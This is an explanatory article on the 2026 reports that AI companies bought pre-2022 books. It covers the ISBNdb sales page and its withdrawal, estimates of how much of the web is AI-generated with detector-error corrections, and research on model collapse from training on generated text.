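# Books printed before AI as a source of text free of AI-generated writing

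## The reports of July 2026 and the claims they make

In the spring and summer of 2026, second-hand booksellers in Europe and North America received bulk orders for old, slow-selling books from buyers who did not say why they wanted them. In July, several news outlets attributed the orders to AI companies, which they said were buying books printed before 2022 because the web is filling with AI-written text and usable text on the internet is running out. An old printed book seems to avoid both problems, since no chatbot could have written it and often nobody has put its text online.

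That explanation mixes claims about a market, which depend on what buyers did and why, with claims about how AI systems learn. The claims about learning are hard to understand without knowing roughly what these systems do with text.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so a 75,000-word book is roughly 100,000 tokens.

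Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through trillions of tokens of general text, and at each position it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that does come next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The model gradually picks up grammar, many facts and the habits of many kinds of prose, because all of these help predict the next token. Later stages use other methods and data to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

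This procedure is the same whoever wrote the text, so if an earlier language model wrote part of the training set, the new model learns to predict that part too. Contamination is AI-generated text that enters a training set without the developer intending it, usually along with other web pages. Synthetic data is AI-generated text that a developer makes, selects and adds on purpose.

Developers look for more text because larger models trained on more of it predict better, although each further improvement of the same size needs a bigger addition than the last. They also want varied text, because a model trained only on web pages cannot learn a detail of local history that appears in one book and nowhere online. Most of the text has come from web crawls, which are dated bulk copies of public web pages, such as those the non-profit Common Crawl publishes. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data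 Commons for AI Training* (2024) describes many language models as relying on website text, with books also playing an important part. Developers use the web partly because it has so much text. A trillion tokens is ten million books of the length above, and someone would have to find, buy and scan each of them.

### What LiFO and GeekWeek reported

On 22 July, the Greek magazine LiFO published *Οι εταιρείες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης αγοράζουν παλιά βιβλία επειδή δεν περιέχουν κείμενα AI* (2026), whose title translates as "AI companies are buying old books because they contain no AI texts". The article's summary described AI as searching old print to escape its own junk, and reported that texts from before 2022 count as "clean".

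Five days later the Polish technology site GeekWeek published a fuller account, *Giganci AI kupują i niszczą stare książki. Trwa wielkie skanowanie* ("AI giants are buying and destroying old books. The great scanning is under way"). According to the article, AI developers have exhausted the internet's resources, and the algorithms' own output has polluted what is there. Technology companies and their intermediaries are therefore buying books by the thousand from dealers in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. They choose non-fiction from the 1970s onward, mainly scholarly works, law, linguistics, economics and regional history, and usually take only one copy of a title, often one that has sat unsold for years. In the destructive scanning that follows, a guillotine cuts off the spine so that the loose pages can go through a scanner at 80 to 120 pages a minute, or about three minutes for a 300-page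 book. GeekWeek put the trade at an estimated 3 million volumes worldwide, about 700,000 of them in Germany.

GeekWeek did not name the source of that estimate. The same two figures had appeared on 22 June in a story by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF. *Jagd auf alte Bücher* ("Hunt for old books") quotes an unnamed German online bookseller who puts the presumed volume at 700,000 titles in Germany alone and three million worldwide. SRF did not explain how he reached the figures. He could see his own orders and had compared notes with colleagues on a dealers' forum, which might support a rough guess for Germany but hardly one for the world. By late July his guess was being reported as an unattributed estimate, and GeekWeek's introduction said the 3 million volumes had already gone from the market.

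In *Kaufen KI-Unternehmen deutsche Antiquariate leer?* ("Are AI companies buying German second-hand bookshops empty?"), Tischer (2026) dated the start of the wave to late April and reported purchases of up to 1,000 copies per dealer. At 1,000 copies each, 700 German dealers could supply 700,000 books, and repeat orders could reduce the number of dealers needed. The 700,000 estimate is therefore not absurd, but it is one trader's guess, and the 3 million figure deserves even less weight.

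Much of the rest of GeekWeek's account also matches SRF's, including the starting date of 1970, the single copies and the list of subjects. These details spread partly through the German broadcaster DW, which cited the SRF story and whose report Codreanu retold in early July in *AI Developers Buy Old Books in Germany to Train Language Models*. SRF did not make the argument about contamination. It said developers wanted the books because they had largely exhausted the freely available text on the web, and because old specialist books preserve earlier stages of the language and fine points of style that the internet lacks. GeekWeek combines SRF's account with a second line of reporting, which LiFO followed.

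The dealers' details do not fit the contamination argument very well. SRF's bookseller described the purchases as non-fiction from 1970 onward with an ISBN, the International Standard Book Number that identifies each edition (though the same story lists novels among the books sold). If the buyers wanted only text free of AI-generated writing, a book from 1955 would serve as well as one from 1985. The numbering system explains the starting date better. Publishers have used ISBNs since the late 1960s, and The Wall Street Journal's *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* reports that AI firms and their suppliers can use them to track which books they have already taken in. Some booksellers suspect that companies are working through the list of ISBNs, according to later reporting by the American technology site 404 Media, quoted by FlowingData. PC Gamer's *AI companies are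 anonymously buying and destroying millions of books* reports that another dealer could find nothing in common among the books ordered from him except that they had ISBNs. One would expect somebody assembling a complete collection to buy one copy of every numbered title, so this pattern reveals little about whether the date of printing matters to the buyers.

*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that a company calling itself 2077AI sent the Dutch antiquarian Pieter de Vries a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles and asked what it would cost to ship them to China. Most dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Routledge. These are close to the newest books that a 2022 cutoff would allow, so the buyer could be looking for recent knowledge without AI-generated text, but could just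 as well want fairly recent academic books and have no view about AI-generated text. The email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

### The sales page of ISBNdb

The claim that AI companies are buying old books because the books contain no AI-generated writing entered the July coverage through Emanuel Maiberg's 404 Media article of 21 July, *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. The full headline adds "Because They're Free of AI Slop", and LiFO's headline the next day was close to a translation of it. Maiberg's evidence for the claim was the website of ISBNdb, which runs a large database of book information and was advertising a service to buy printed books in bulk for AI developers.

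ISBNdb's pitch described books as "curated, peer-reviewed, domain-specific human knowledge", which is too generous a description of the cookbooks and biographies that the German dealers were selling. The company also claimed that print from before the era of large language models is "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination", a phrase that Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026) quotes from the story. The guarantee depends on the printing date, because a book printed before 2022 predates ChatGPT and nobody can alter the copy afterwards. A buyer who knows that date therefore doesn't have to estimate whether a person wrote each page, as a buyer of web text must.

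The company's article gave developers two reasons to pay for the guarantee. One was model collapse, the progressive loss of variety and accuracy in models trained, generation after generation, on earlier models' output. The other was data poisoning, in which authors who object to AI training plant text designed to damage any model that learns from it. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Antique hard copy the best antidote to AI slop*, the article's title began "How Authors Are Fighting Back Against AI Training", which suggests that the company was at least as concerned about sabotage as about AI-generated text, although the headlines focused on the latter. To guard against poisoning, the article recommended "source discipline", meaning that a developer should know where its data comes from before using it. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* describes how this also became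 a selling point for lawyers, since a developer that buys the printed books and keeps the receipts can show how it obtained every text.

In its pitch, ISBNdb also offered orders of 1,000 to 1 million books, promised every client a non-disclosure agreement, and warned that a headline about an AI company destroying two million books would win no sympathy.

404 Media endorsed the sales argument as well as quoting it. Maiberg wrote that ISBNdb "correctly notes" that much of the text available for scraping today is likely to include AI-generated writing, which could lead to model collapse. Other outlets described the offer as an established trade, although nothing in the sales page showed that anyone had placed an order. Futurism wrote that ISBNdb "now helps AI companies bulk-buy" books, according to the extract in beSpacific's *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to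 Train Models*. PC Gamer went further and named ISBNdb as an example of the middlemen that Anthropic and other AI providers were hiring.

ISBNdb then took the offer down. In a first notice, quoted by PC Gamer, the company called the page "part of exploring demand" and said it had chosen to "pivot away from that direction". On 30 July it issued a stronger statement, which 404 Media published. ISBNdb said that it had never purchased, scanned or sold a book, for AI training or for any other purpose, that the page was "a test of market interest", and that no such service had ever existed. It told Fortune much the same. The denial seems to conflict with the promise of a strict agreement "on every engagement", which suggests that there had been engagements, but advertisements for untried services often use such wording. LiFO and GeekWeek had both published their reports before the 30 July statement.

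### What survives the withdrawal

ISBNdb's page is weak evidence of the buyers' motives whether or not the statement is true. If it is true, the company had no AI customers for books, and the page shows only what a marketer thought would appeal to them. If it is false and the company did broker books, the page is still an advertisement, and a customer could have bought for reasons quite different from those advertised. The remark of the Berlin antiquarian who, according to Nasha Niva, called books from before generative AI "pure" texts is also weak evidence, because booksellers know what people ordered from them but have to guess why.

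The evidence for the purchases does not depend on ISBNdb. Dealers in several countries had described the orders weeks before 404 Media's story. Court records also document Anthropic's book scanning, and 404 Media tracked a shipment to an Amazon facility, as Willison noted in August in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (2026). It remains uncertain how many of the other orders come from AI companies. Zoom Books, the Canadian company behind many of the German orders, told SRF that its business was ordinary recycling and resale. SRF's bookseller thought resale was out of the question because nobody had wanted these books for years. The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026) concluded on 5 August that AI companies are a very possible destination, but that nobody outside the trade knows how many of the orders are theirs or whether the buyers will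 destroy the books.

The technical claims do not depend on ISBNdb either. Whether AI-generated text damages a model is a question for experiments, and the answer does not depend on whether the person who raised it had books to sell. Buyers may also have had other reasons for buying even if the claims are right, or may have acted on a mistaken belief. The motives and the science therefore need to be examined separately.

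Taken apart, the rationale in the July reports consists of four claims:

1. AI-generated text has contaminated the web.
2. Contamination harms the models that developers train on it.
3. Usable text is running out.
4. Old print supplies clean text in useful amounts.

The first two claims give a developer a reason to look beyond the web only if both are true. A web full of AI-generated text would be no great problem if models could learn from it without harm, or if developers could filter most of it out. An experiment in which a model degrades badly after training on AI-generated text is hard to apply to real models without knowing how much of that text their training sets contain and how much human writing remains alongside it. Developers also don't avoid all AI-generated text. An Anthropic spokesperson told Sataua that the company trains Claude on public web data, commercially acquired datasets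 and "internally generated data", a phrase that probably covers synthetic data.

The scarcity argument is separate from the contamination argument, and would apply even if people had written every word on the web. It also favours different books. A developer short of text would benefit from a human-written book from 2025, while one worried about contamination has a reason to stop at 2022. SRF's June story makes only the scarcity argument, LiFO's headline makes only the contamination argument, and GeekWeek makes both.

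Either argument is a reason to buy second-hand books only if the claim about old print holds, and that depends on much more than when the books were printed. The scans have to be accurate enough to learn from, there have to be enough books to make a difference to a training set of trillions of tokens, and their text has to add something the developer doesn't already have. If the appeal is that the text is free of AI writing, print also has to compete with every other text of the same age, including copies of the web saved before 2022, which can be used without cutting up books to scan them.

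## How much of the web is AI-generated

Web pages rarely state whether a person or a program wrote them, so researchers have to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 10% to 74%, mainly because the studies count different pages and define "AI-generated" differently. Detector errors account for some of the remaining difference.

### Detectors and their errors

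Researchers measure how much of the web is AI-generated by running a detector on a sample of pages with known dates, usually from Common Crawl. They should then correct the result for the detector's mistakes, but some of the best-known studies don't.

A detector is a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. The company Pangram Labs trained its detectors on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, a free detector, needs no labelled examples. It measures how well language models predict a text, because AI-generated text tends to be easier for them to predict. It can therefore mistake text that the models have memorised for AI writing. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to classify whole websites, and its false alarms included a site that hosts the Bible.

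Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it catches. The flagged pages in a sample are the AI-generated pages it caught plus the human pages it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

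Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 12% of a sample of web pages, catches 90% of AI-generated pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, the true AI-generated share is (12 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 11.4%. The two kinds of error almost cancel here, but often they don't. If the same detector flagged only 3% of the pages, the true share would be about 1.1%, and most of the flagged pages would be human-written. If it flagged 12% but caught only 36% of AI-generated pages, the true share would be about 29%.

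*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) measured the 36% figure for Open Pangram, the free version of Pangram's detector, on text in languages other than English. The detector caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text in one large benchmark.

False positives are easier to measure, because nearly everything on the web before 2022 can serve as human text. Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. In crawls from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. To check that these were mistakes, the team ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

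How often detectors miss AI text is harder to measure, because researchers have to generate the test passages themselves, and these may not resemble what people publish. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed 1% or less of the passages that a model wrote from a short, plain prompt. When the model had seen five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. Nobody knows how much of the AI text on the web is written this way, but if a lot of it is, the published estimates of AI's share are too low.

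### New pages

The highest figures come from counts of newly published pages, including two by the marketing agency Graphite. The first covered 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-generated articles had briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The second, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), used 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three detectors. The AI-generated share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in early 2025, then stayed close to half and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

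The errors Graphite measured in its detectors are so small that the formula changes the latest figure by only about 0.3 percentage points. Its choice of pages matters much more. Graphite kept only pages that had a publication date, at least 100 words and a label in their code marking them as articles, and that its own software classified as articles or lists. Companies produce pages like that in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. The result can therefore fairly be summarized as "half of new articles" but not as "half of new pages".

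*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reported that 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 contained at least some AI-generated text. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, ran the study with a detector it had built and was about to release to its customers. In the company's breakdown, which Gandon (2026) repeated on a mailing list about web standards, only 2.5% of the pages were purely AI-generated, while 71.7% mixed human and AI writing.

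*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The team sampled pages from August 2022 to May 2025 using the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of web pages. They took the oldest saved copy of each page and tested its longest English paragraph with Pangram's detector, which they chose after comparing four. They found that Binoculars, another detector, caught 100% of a set of AI texts in plain form but 88.6% when the same texts were inside a web page's code. They did not correct the 35% estimate for errors. After choosing Pangram's detector, they applied for and received a research grant from the company to cover its use.

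Newspapers publish much less AI-generated text than the web at large. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The two labels together covered 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, so they had an interest in the detector looking good, but their result hardly exaggerates the problem.

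### All pages

A crawl also contains pages from before ChatGPT, which lower the overall share of AI-generated text. If the web held equal amounts of text from each of ten years, and 40% of the text from the last three years but none of the earlier text was AI-generated, the share for the whole web would be 12%. Reports of 40% for new text and 12% for the whole web would then both be correct.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from a July 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. They found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of the pages, and in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those that do are not a random selection, according to Pew's methodology.

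Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and detector, and added Binoculars as a second detector for pages containing English. Their sample was far larger, with 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, and their correction was more elaborate, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For pages only in English, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's.

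Most of that difference seems to come from the pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of the pages in the archive. If none of the shorter pages were AI-generated, 32.8% of the longer English pages would be roughly 19% of all English pages. The team calculates that its detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. It writes that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range. Part of the remaining difference is probably AI-generated text that Pew's detector missed, because Pew did not correct for it. Pew's detector flagged 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that as the false-positive rate and 72% as the true-positive rate, the formula raises Pew's 10% to 12.7%. This is only a rough adjustment, since the two teams set the detector differently.

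The higher estimate is more relevant to training data because a page with only a menu and two lines of text is of little use to a developer. Long pages were also about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI-generated text (30.2% compared with 15.2%), so the AI-generated share of the web is probably higher when measured by tokens than by pages.

The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages in 2026 because more of them are AI-generated or because it misclassifies more of that year's human writing, and the flags alone don't distinguish these causes. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. Their estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every full version of the model with this assumption and an AI share that could change over time. In a small pilot where the false-positive rate could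 drift from crawl to crawl, estimates of the final AI share ranged from 9% to 22%.

The AI-generated share of the web has clearly risen, though unevenly. By the same team's estimates, it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. In August 2026 it was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most heavily linked sites, such as WordPress.org and Wikimedia's sites, and 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which mainly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Even where the share of new pages has levelled off, as in Graphite's count, the share of all pages keeps rising for a while as new pages are added. A 2022 Europol estimate, cited by Axios, that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026 was far too high for the text of web pages.

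### What is left after filtering

Developers filter web crawls before training on them. FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, illustrates the usual steps. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers extracted the main text of each page, blocked adult sites, kept documents that a language classifier scored as English, and removed repetitive or badly formed ones, such as those in which few lines end with punctuation. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only the 1.3 trillion tokens that another classifier rated as most educational, but none of the steps used for either version tests for AI writing.

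Filtering can therefore raise or lower the AI-generated share. In the example where 12% of the web is AI-generated, suppose the filters keep 20% of human-written pages. If the filters keep 30% of AI-generated pages, because these tend to be long and tidy, the AI-generated share of the training set rises to 17%. If they keep only 10%, because many such pages are repetitive, it falls to about 6%.

*DeGenTWeb* comes closest to measuring this share. To find pages that their detector could judge, He and Govindan filtered 50 million pages archived between 2020 and July 2026 much as a developer would. They kept English pages of at least 200 tokens, applied the quality filter of another open training set, Dolma, and dropped pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site. About a fifth of the pages remained. The length requirement removed most of the others. Only 32% of the pages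 were in English and long enough, and the quality filter reduced that only to 27%.

Among the sites that still had 15 usable pages, 20.9% of those archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. These shares of sites can't be converted directly into shares of text. The researchers also call them lower bounds, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models, and the true figures could be a good deal higher. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. Judging 15 pages together partly compensates for this and reduced missed sites to about 2% in tests, but most of the test sites were generated by older models.

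Ordinary filters catch cruder machine text. Some site owners run a program called Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a reconstruction of FineWeb's process kept 3.0% of the maze pages in Common Crawl. A search of 443 million FineWeb documents found one such page, which the language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent pages from a language model should pass these filters much more often.

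The share of AI-generated text in a training set also depends on how many years of crawls the developer combines, since older crawls dilute newer ones, and on whether the developer filters the text with an AI detector. This share matters most for contamination, but it is the least certain because the leading companies publish neither detail.

### Mixed writing

The studies also disagree about what counts as AI-generated:

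| Study | Pages counted | Date of the pages | What counts as AI-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | January–March 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 49.9% |
| Law | New pages | April 2025 | Any AI-generated text | 74.2% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Russell and colleagues | New US newspaper articles | June–September 2025 | Partly or wholly AI-generated | 9.1% |
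| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | At least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age with 500 characters of text | August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 23.6% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with 15 pages left after filtering | January–July 2026 | Site mostly machine-written | 20.9% |

Many people now write with a language model's help, so there is no natural boundary between human and AI-generated writing. A person may ask a model to correct the grammar of a finished article, or may change a few words in an article that the model wrote. In Ahrefs' data, the AI-generated share of the same set of pages is 2.5% if mixed pages are excluded and 74.2% if they are included.

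Detectors also give very different estimates of how common mixed human and AI writing is. Ahrefs' detector found it on 71.7% of new pages. In Graphite's sample, GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. Visokay and colleagues also tested their detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which typically produced about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

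A precise figure for the whole web would therefore mean little. For pages with enough text to be worth training on, the more careful studies are consistent with an AI-generated share of between a fifth and a third in mid-2026. That share includes an unknown amount of human writing that a model has revised.

### Machine translation before 2022

Machine-written text was on the web long before ChatGPT, because free translation programs have been online since 1997. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for it in Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They collected 6.4 billion sentences that appeared on the web in at least two languages, and found that 57.1% of them appeared in three or more. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests machine translation.

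The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that had a translation, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of English sentences had one, and that figure includes originals as well as translations. The researchers' spot checks suggest that much of the translated material began as low-quality English articles, probably written to earn advertising money, which someone then machine-translated into many languages at once. English text from those years is therefore relatively free of machine translation, but in languages with little text online, machine translations made up a large part of all the text on the web. A web page saved in one of those languages before 2022 may well be a machine translation, even though it predates ChatGPT.

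## How models degrade when trained on earlier models' output

The best-known evidence that AI-generated text harms the models trained on it first appeared in *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues that introduced the term "model collapse". Nature published a revised version in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. ISBNdb, in its pitch, and 404 Media, in its article, both relied on this idea when they warned about AI-generated text.

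### The cycle and its errors

Researchers fit a model to human data, use the model to generate a new data set, fit a second model to that set, and repeat the process. Each round introduces errors because the model doesn't capture its data exactly and the generated set doesn't match the model exactly. Later rounds build on these errors because the original data are never used again.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the errors to three causes. The main one is finite sampling. A generated data set is a limited sample, so it can leave out things the model produces only occasionally. The second is the model's limited capacity, which causes errors however large the sample. If the data have two peaks and the model can represent only a single bell curve, the curve will put much of its probability between the peaks, where there may have been no data. On its own, this error would arise only in the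 first generation, because the second model could copy the first one's bell curve exactly. The third cause is imperfect training, in which the procedure that adjusts the parameters settles on a worse fit than the model could achieve. These errors can partly cancel each other, but more often they add up.

Model collapse has an early and a late stage. In the early stage, models lose the tails of the original distribution, which in text means rare words, facts and styles. In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

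### Two worked examples

Finite sampling is enough to cause both stages. Suppose that a phrase makes up 1 in 1,000 of the phrases in a body of text, and that a model with exactly the right frequencies generates 1,000 phrases. The chance that none of them is the phrase in question is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. If the next model simply counts frequencies, it gives a missing phrase a probability of zero, and the phrase can't return in any later generation. A phrase that survives the first round can still disappear in the next. After ten rounds, the chance that it has gone is about 84%. If the cycle continues for long enough, one phrase takes over the entire output, and the chance that it is this one is only 1 in 1,000.

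Larger samples greatly slow the process. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurs in the original data. With 100,000 phrases per round instead of 1,000, the phrase in the example would occur about 100 times at the start. By the paper's formula, the chance of losing it within 100 rounds would be at most 37%.

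A real language model computes probabilities from parameters that all phrases share, rather than by counting phrases, so a phrase missing from its training data usually still has a small probability. The loss is therefore less complete than in the example, although some common methods of generating text set small probabilities to zero.

The other example concerns variety. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and draw n numbers from it. Then fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is on average too low, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. If each new curve supplies the sample for the next, the average share of the original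 variance left after t generations is

(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations. With n = 1,000,000, more than 99.9% remains.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but this doesn't prevent collapse. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated changes of this kind tend to shrink a number (a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%). Most chains shrink, while a few end up with a variance large enough to keep the average constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with a fixed sample size the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1. In the preprint, they also fitted a model with two bell curves to 1,000 points per round. The fitted shape was clearly wrong by round 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by round 2,000.

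With trillions of training tokens, this kind of sampling error would barely affect common words or the overall spread of topics within a few generations. It would still affect anything that appears only once or twice, and a web-sized collection contains a vast number of these rare items. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that performance on rare entities deteriorates early.

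### The experiment with a language model

For their test on language models, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller body of text, using a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. Then they divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds. The prompts always came from the original articles, so human text guided the output in every generation, even when none remained in the training set.

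The team measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of 1 in 34, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34 on human-written test articles from the same collection.

In the run that kept no original data, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points. The paper's phrase, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", describes the increase rather than the level, since the first model was already at 34 and the published chart runs from 35 to 60. *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 53 for the ninth generation, a rise of about 19 points, which is close to the low end of the paper's figures. That is a large deterioration, but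 the ninth-generation models still predicted the test articles much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

In the other run, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original human text, and perplexity rose only slightly. The team also trained these models for ten epochs (full passes over the data) instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human text, though that is the more plausible reason for the improvement.

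In the paper's samples, the first model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a plausible but self-contradictory passage about Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To check whether repetition was causing the collapse, the team penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original setting.

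They also used the first model to score the text from later generations. The first model gave a high probability to more and more of that text, as expected if the tails were disappearing. But the later models also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have generated, so they were adding their own errors as well as losing rare text.

The team's method of generating text may have contributed to the narrowing. They used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. Because beam search itself favours common phrases, the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from that preference and how much from finite sampling.

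The speed of collapse can also depend on how the software sets its random seed, the starting number that determines all its later random draws. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output for three generations. When they used the same seed for every request in every generation, the same draws favoured the same phrases each time, and training reinforced those phrases. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed the seed between generations, the share ended at 0.95.

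Giving each request its own seed prevented the rapid loss of variety in all seven models that had suffered from it. Five of the eight models then drifted slowly, while the other three became incoherent within three generations even though their variety scores stayed high. Reused seeds therefore explain some reports of very fast collapse, but not all of the damage. They probably don't explain the results in Nature, which came from beam search, because that method normally uses no random draws.

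In the 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that their language-model results showed "only early signs of model collapse". They fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones on generated text, citing the carbon emissions of training from scratch. Their evidence for late collapse came from mathematical arguments and simpler models. One of these models generated handwritten digits, and by the twentieth generation its output was a blend of all ten.

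The Nature paper nevertheless ends with a recommendation close to the booksellers' argument, though it doesn't mention books. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that developers would need continued access to the original data and to new human writing. They added that training might become increasingly difficult without web data from before the mass adoption of language models or direct access to large amounts of human-generated data.

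### Image models and the choice of what to keep

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained every generation from scratch, but on images instead of text. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained one type of model on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality by how many generated images resembled real ones, and diversity by how much of the range of real images the model covered.

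When each model trained only on its predecessor's images, both quality and diversity fell. Faint cross-hatched marks on the faces became stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. The team then sampled images from the models in a way that favoured typical, high-quality ones, which preserved quality but made diversity fall even faster.

This result is relevant to the web because people publish the AI-generated passages they like rather than a random sample, and many systems are set to favor likely words. If text behaves like the images, such selection could keep AI-generated pages fluent and accurate while making them more alike, so a developer checking pages for quality might not notice a problem.

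Alemohammad and colleagues also tried two ways of including real images. In one, they kept the original photographs in every generation and added generated images from all the earlier models. Quality and diversity still fell, but more slowly. The photographs' share of the data shrank with each generation, and by the sixth there were five generated images for every photograph.

When each generation received fresh real data as well as images from the previous model, errors settled at a stable level instead of growing without limit. This setup resembles repeatedly crawling a web where people are still writing. The error level depended on the amounts of real and generated data, not on how good the first model had been. In simulations with bell curves, a moderate amount of generated data even improved the result, because it carried over information from earlier real samples. Beyond a threshold,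 generated data made the result worse, and this threshold was lower when sampling favoured typical output more strongly.

### What losing rare text does to scaling

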